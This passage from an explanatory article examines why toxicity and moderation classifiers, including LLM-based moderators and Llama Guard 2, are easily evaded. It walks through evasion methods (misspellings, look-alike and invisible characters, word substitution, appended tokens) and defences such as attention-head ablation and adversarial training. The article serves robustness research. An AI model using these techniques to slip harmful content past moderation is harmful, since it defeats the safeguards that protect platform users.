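| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 88.8% | 78.6% |

Most of these models resisted the attack best in the abuse category, but it still succeeded there nearly half the time against the strongest model. Capable language models are evidently vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adjusting to their outputs, even if TextBugger's misspellings barely affect them.

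These are again evasion rates, and the moderators might have passed many of the original messages without rewriting, because those messages had already escaped one moderation system. The check on meaning is also imperfect, as people agreed with the judging model 83.8% of the time on rewrites that passed the moderator and met the cut-off for harmful meaning. Jian and colleagues still consider their rates conservative, because the judging model underestimated harm more often than it overestimated it.

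Three small models were also tested before and after extra training on moderation data from real platforms, which would normally make a detector more accurate on ordinary posts. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for another and from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third.

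## Why an accurate classifier can be easy to fool

Detectors that did well on clean text have often missed much of the same toxicity once someone altered the text. This is partly because of what an accuracy test measures and partly because of how detectors turn text into a score.

### Average error and worst-case error

An accuracy test uses texts as they usually occur. Let F be the detector, x a text and y its correct label, and let "error" be 1 when the detector is wrong and 0 when it is right. If E stands for the average over ordinary texts, then one minus the accuracy is

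expected error = E[ error(F(x), y) ]

An attacker can choose any text from A(x), the set that contains x and all its altered versions that keep the meaning. The detector fails if it misjudges even one of them:

expected worst-case error = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of error(F(x′), y) ]

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines ordinary and robust performance with the same two kinds of average, but the attacker slightly changes an image's pixel values. For toxic texts, the worst-case error is the evasion rate of an attacker with unlimited attempts.

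The worst-case error is at least as high as the ordinary error, because A(x) includes the unaltered text, and it can be far higher. The six-letter insult in the earlier example has 131,072 possible spellings, so a detector that recognised 99.9% of them would still miss about 131. If commenters picked spellings at random, its detection rate would be 99.9%, but an attacker could get any comment with that insult past it by using one of the missed spellings.

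Testers can rarely check every text in A(x), so a published attack success rate is usually a lower bound, provided the altered texts are still toxic. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that attack success rose smoothly with the computing power spent on the attack, even against adversarially trained models.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested models that score text for search engines and for chatbot training. The attack program could make up to 512 successive edits, trying 256 candidates at each step. Against models without adversarial training, it succeeded in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of edit. Smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were. The task was easier than evading moderation, though, because the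 program only had to make a bad text outscore a good one and didn't have to preserve the bad text's meaning.

### A detector that knows one word

Consider a detector with a single rule. It starts from a score of −2 and adds 4 if the word "idiot" appears, then converts the score s into a toxicity value:

toxicity = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The word "idiot" raises s from −2 to 2 and the toxicity from 0.12 to 0.88. A misspelled "idiot" isn't in the detector's vocabulary, so it adds nothing to s and the comment gets 0.12.

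Suppose that every toxic comment in a test calls somebody an idiot, that 2% of them misspell the word, and that no harmless comment contains it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the 98% of toxic comments that spell the word correctly and flags no harmless ones. An attacker can evade it every time by misspelling the word, yet its accuracy is 99% if half the comments are toxic and 99.9% if one in twenty is.

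The vendor has little incentive to fix this in ordinary training, because all the misspellings together lower the detection rate by only two points. If the vendor adds the most common ones to the vocabulary and catches half of the misspelled comments, the detection rate rises to 99%. The attacker then switches to a misspelling that wasn't added and still succeeds every time.

Real detectors weigh many words and their context, but a few words often decide the result. TextBugger fooled Perspective by altering about three words per comment. The one-word detector also raises false alarms, giving "You are not an idiot" a toxicity of 0.88. Similarly, Perspective gave high scores to negated insults in 2017, and several services in the 2025 audit raised false alarms over the names of minority groups.

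The detector would be harder to fool if it relied on more words. If it also added 4 for "stupid" and 4 for "pathetic", a comment with all three insults would score 10, and an attacker would have to disguise all of them. But if nearly every toxic comment in the test already contains a correctly spelled "idiot", adding the other two words would barely change the measured accuracy.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. High accuracy on a fixed kind of data often depends on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in that data but can break when conditions change. Methods that discourage shortcuts often reduce accuracy on the original data. A classifier that correctly treats "idiot" as an insult is still using a shortcut if it recognizes the insult by only one spelling.

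### What reaches the model

Before a language model processes a comment, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces (tokens) and replaces each one with a number. People easily read "idi0t" as "idiot", but the model may receive quite different numbers for the two spellings, depending on the tokeniser.

A whole-word tokeniser may replace "idi0t" with a general marker for unknown words, which discards the spelling. A subword tokeniser, the usual kind in current language models, splits a rare word into fragments from its vocabulary, perhaps "id", "i", "0" and "t". This preserves the spelling, but the model may have learned little about this sequence of fragments, whereas "idiot" appeared many times in its training data. The model can learn common misspellings if they appear there too.

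A model that works with characters or bytes still receives four of the five original letters. It may recognise the word more easily, but it has to learn how letters form words. Look-alike letters are still difficult because a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one has a different code. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Jigsaw's byte-based model handled altered comments better than its subword models. In the DeepWordBug study, a character-based model was much more robust than a word-based one on encyclopedia entries but slightly less robust on news articles.

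Characters that readers can't distinguish can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. Chai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma on a hate-speech detector based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses subword tokens. Look-alike and invisible characters lowered the detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. The attack altered only texts that the detector had classified correctly, so it succeeded on about 86% of them.

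Not every odd spelling has this effect. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small study, applied a preset list of edits to text messages and submitted them to a DistilBERT-based spam filter. The filter's confidence changed only slightly in the examples shown. The paper suggests that an edit's effect depends on the design of the attack and on how the edit interacts with the tokeniser and the meaning of the text. Preset edits are also a weaker test than edits chosen for their effect on the score.

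Better tokenisation also wouldn't stop attacks that use correctly spelled words. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, replacing words with plausible alternatives from a language model fooled models with fewer edits than simple changes such as swapping letters or deleting words. It took an average of 34 edits rather than 63 for models that retrieve search results, and 49 rather than 98 for models that rate chatbot answers. Some of the replacements may have changed the text's meaning, so the gap could be smaller for an attacker who has to keep an insult intact.

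### Weaknesses in common

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that transfer attacks work because models trained on the same kind of data learn to rely on the same fragile clues, so an alteration that reverses those clues can fool all of them. In toxicity detection, the most obvious shared clues are insults. "Idiot" indicates toxicity in almost any collection of comments, so detectors from different vendors probably all rely on it, and a misspelling that fools one may fool others.

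The effect of shared training data is less clear. In TaeBench, Detoxify, which had probably trained on comments similar to those used for the attacked models, lost far more than OpenAI's service. The 2018 TextBugger results show the opposite pattern. The fastText and IBM detectors had trained on the same Wikipedia comments as the local models, but the transferred texts fooled them less often than they fooled ParallelDots and Aylien. Those two were also easier to attack directly, but the difference remains after accounting for that. Transferred texts succeeded a little under half as often as direct attacks against fastText and IBM, 54% as often against ParallelDots, and 66% as often against Aylien. Relying on the same insults may therefore matter more than training on the same dataset.

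A newer test shows that an overall transfer rate can understate how often altered toxic text evades moderation. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked versions of BERT and RoBERTa that they had trained on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate used in the 2025 audit. They then submitted the successful texts to Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's screening model. Only 14.6% of the texts made against BERT and 8.3% of those made against RoBERTa also fooled Llama Guard 2, which the paper calls negligible. But these figures include harmless texts altered to look toxic. Among toxic texts alone, the transfer rates were 42.2% and 30.8%. A direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80.5% of toxic and harmless texts combined.

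Shared weaknesses also limit the benefit of combining services. If two services each miss 30% of altered texts, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same texts.

### Switching off one attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also looked for the parts of each model that the attacks exploit. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa they used each have 144 attention heads, components that control how much each token affects the processing of the others. They trained both models on Jigsaw comments and, separately, on ToxiGen. They replaced words in the test texts using a white-box attack, which has access to a model's internals. Then they set the output of one head at a time to zero and checked how the model's answers changed.

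Switching off a single attention head in RoBERTa raised its accuracy on the altered Jigsaw texts by 70.4 percentage points. Switching off two heads lowered its accuracy on unaltered comments only slightly, from 94.45% to 93.89%. In both models, the head that mattered most for classifying unaltered Jigsaw comments was also the one most involved in the errors on altered ones.

This suggests that one component accounted for much of both the accuracy and the weakness. A detector that relies on a few telling words would fit this pattern, because Jigsaw's toxic comments are easier to recognise from their vocabulary than ToxiGen's.

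The result is much less impressive as a defence against evasion than the 70.4-point gain suggests. Accuracy on the altered texts started near zero only because the researchers kept just the texts that fooled the model. The attack fooled RoBERTa on 2,415 of 7,400 Jigsaw comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least three quarters of the 2,415 were harmless comments altered to cause false alarms. Switching off a head that detects toxicity makes the model flag less, which corrects false alarms but doesn't help it catch the insults it missed.

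The researchers repeated the test with different proportions of toxic text. The results for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, with two heads off, were:

| Share of test texts that were toxic | Accuracy lost on clean text | Accuracy gained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

Accuracy on a mixed test set is a weighted average of accuracy on its toxic and harmless texts, so these figures lie close to a straight line that readers can extend to 100% toxic text. By that estimate, a platform that switched off these heads to stop disguised insults would miss about 41 more of every 100 clean toxic comments and catch almost no more altered ones. The loss on clean text was under 0.6 points in the headline result because only 7.9% of the comments were toxic. On a balanced set, switching off just the first head lowered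 accuracy by 11.6 points.

The method's results also varied across datasets and models. On ToxiGen, switching off one head recovered only about 23.5 points for each model. Some of this gain was a real improvement in detecting evasion. Extending the ToxiGen figures for RoBERTa in the same way gives a gain of about 40 points on altered toxic texts, with no loss of detection on clean ones. Retraining on altered texts still worked better. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered ToxiGen texts to 58.9%, compared with 29.8% with two heads off.

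Switching off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 heads recovered 37.3 points. None of the ten heads that mattered most for clean text were among the ten most involved in errors under attack, so the overlap found in the Jigsaw models is not a general rule. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure how much switching off the head lowered Llama Guard 2's accuracy on clean text. They also tested the changed models only on texts made to fool the original ones, so a new attack might have exposed other weaknesses.

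The two Jigsaw models, BERT and RoBERTa, had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comments (94.9% and 94.5%), but the attack fooled BERT on 67.9% of the 7,400 texts and RoBERTa on 32.6%. The attack used a version of BERT to suggest replacement words, so it may have suited BERT better, which could explain part of the difference. Most of the altered texts were again harmless comments, but accuracy would not have predicted the difference on those either.

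### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

A detector may be weak under attack because of how its developers trained it, or because accuracy makes that weakness unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which it is unavoidable.

In the example, a classifier has to tell two equally common classes apart. One strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time. Many weak clues are each barely better than a guess, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on them. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can make all the weak ones point to the wrong class, but can't reverse the strong one.

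A classifier that is 99% accurate makes at most 10 errors in 1,000 cases. The strong clue is wrong in 50 of these cases, and the classifier must get at least 40 of those right by following the weak clues instead. Now suppose an attacker reverses the weak clues in all 1,000 cases. In 950 of them, the strong clue is right and the weak clues are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these from the 50 earlier cases in which the clues disagreed, so it still follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 right. To reach 190, it must have made all 10 of its original errors where the clues disagreed and none where they agreed. It therefore gets the other 50 cases wrong, because all the clues there now point to the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

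In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

As a classifier's error without an attack approaches zero, its accuracy under attack also approaches zero. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be 95% accurate with or without the attack. The conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the task itself, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

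*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar pattern in practice. Across 18 image classifiers, smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted curves, the change needed at 80% accuracy is about a third of that needed at 60%. The paper suggests that learning to tell similar dog breeds apart makes a model sensitive to small details, which improves its accuracy but also gives an attacker more to exploit.

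Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real images don't resemble the constructed example. (This is a different group from the one that tested the thirteen moderation systems.) They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in such experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031.

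If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to alterations smaller than r. It can do this by assigning each image to the nearest class, because such an alteration moves an image less than halfway towards any other class. Accuracy and robustness conflict in the constructed example because its classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image models comes from current training methods.

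Their proof shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The most robust combination of methods they tried gave 84.7% and 52.3%. The robust methods fell short partly because they fitted the training images much better than new ones. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a paper from October 2026, still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

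Neither theory applies directly to toxic text. A toxic comment can differ from a harmless one by a single word, as when adding "not" turns "You are an idiot" into a denial, so toxic text lacks the gap between classes that protects images. But an attacker on a comment site has to keep the text toxic. If A(x) contains only versions that readers still consider toxic, no text in it should be labelled harmless, and a detector could in principle be both accurate and robust. Human readers came close to this in the TextBugger study, labelling altered texts correctly almost as often as clean ones.

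Attacks on text also differ from the example in Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker makes tiny changes to every clue at once, so relying on one strong clue is safest. Somebody disguising an insult usually makes a large change to a few words, which defeats a detector that relies on one strong clue. For text, it may be safer to rely on many words.

In experiments with text, making models more robust has not always made them less accurate. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that adversarial training made models more robust but slightly less accurate on clean text. Howe and colleagues found that a few rounds of adversarial training lowered attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, while clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. In TaeBench, F1 rose slightly when the added texts included harmless examples.

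Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of adversarial training. For models that reorder search results, average performance on clean text rose from 61.5 to 62.4, while the success rate of simple edits fell from 94.2% to 80.8%. For models that rate chatbot answers, performance fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9, and attack success fell from 93.3% to 62.7%. When they used only one kind of training, models trained to resist edited words often remained vulnerable to inserted sentences, and vice versa.

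### Larger models and better understanding

Accuracy and robustness could rise together if both come from a better understanding of language. In "You're an idi0t and nobody here can stand you", the words after "idi0t" show that the writer is being hostile. A detector that understood them could flag the comment without recognising the misspelled word, and the same ability would help it catch ordinary comments that only imply an insult.

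Some evidence supports this. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that attacks generally succeeded less often against larger versions of two model families, T5 and OPT, and suggests that larger models understand language more deeply. Two sizes of a third family, Llama, were almost equally robust. The paper also found that accuracy levelled off above a certain size, while differences in robustness were more distinct. So even where larger models were more robust, their accuracy would have been a poor guide to how much more robust they were.

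Howe and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, training Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to classify text. Their attack used access to the model's internal workings to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly. The accuracies in the table are the lowest from repeated training runs.

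| Task | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Attack success in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear improvement |

Accuracy rose by eight or nine points on both the film reviews and the word-length task, but only the film-review models became more robust. This may be because understanding language helps more with judging a review than with comparing the lengths of two words. That doesn't explain the spam results, where a model more than 50 times as large was easier to fool. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, also varied by task. None of these tasks is toxicity detection, and the attacks added strings of tokens rather than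 disguising insults, so the figures can't be applied directly to moderation services.

In one further test, where Qwen2.5 chatbots had to refuse harmful requests, the larger chatbots did prove harder to attack. They also refused more of the unaltered requests. Howe and colleagues attribute the larger chatbots' advantage to safety training, which the chatbots had already received and which larger models seem to learn from more efficiently.

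Comparisons between models also depend on how researchers measure lost accuracy. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested models that combine several types of data, such as text and images, on imperfect inputs. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to remain more accurate on imperfect data. But after adjusting for their higher starting accuracy, several of the best lost accuracy faster than the others. These imperfections were accidental rather than introduced by an attacker, but differences in performance on clean data made the 2026 test of moderation systems similarly hard to interpret.

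A defence can also make a detector's accuracy on ordinary language more useful against an attacker. Chai and colleagues use a language model to reword each incoming text several times, run a detector on all the versions and average the results. If the rewording turns a disguised insult back into ordinary language, the detector's accuracy on ordinary language determines whether it catches the insult. They prove that the probability of a correct answer has a lower limit that rises with the number of rewordings.

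The proof assumes that the rewordings keep the original meaning, but some of the paraphrases in Achara and Chhabra's audit didn't. A platform using this defence would also have to pay for extra processing of every comment.

Changes that raise accuracy can therefore have very different effects on robustness. The vendor of the one-word detector could raise its detection rate from 98% to 99% by adding common misspellings to the vocabulary, or by replacing the detector with a model that infers the insult from the rest of the sentence. Both versions could get the same score on clean text, but the first would always miss a misspelling that isn't in its vocabulary, while the second might still catch it.
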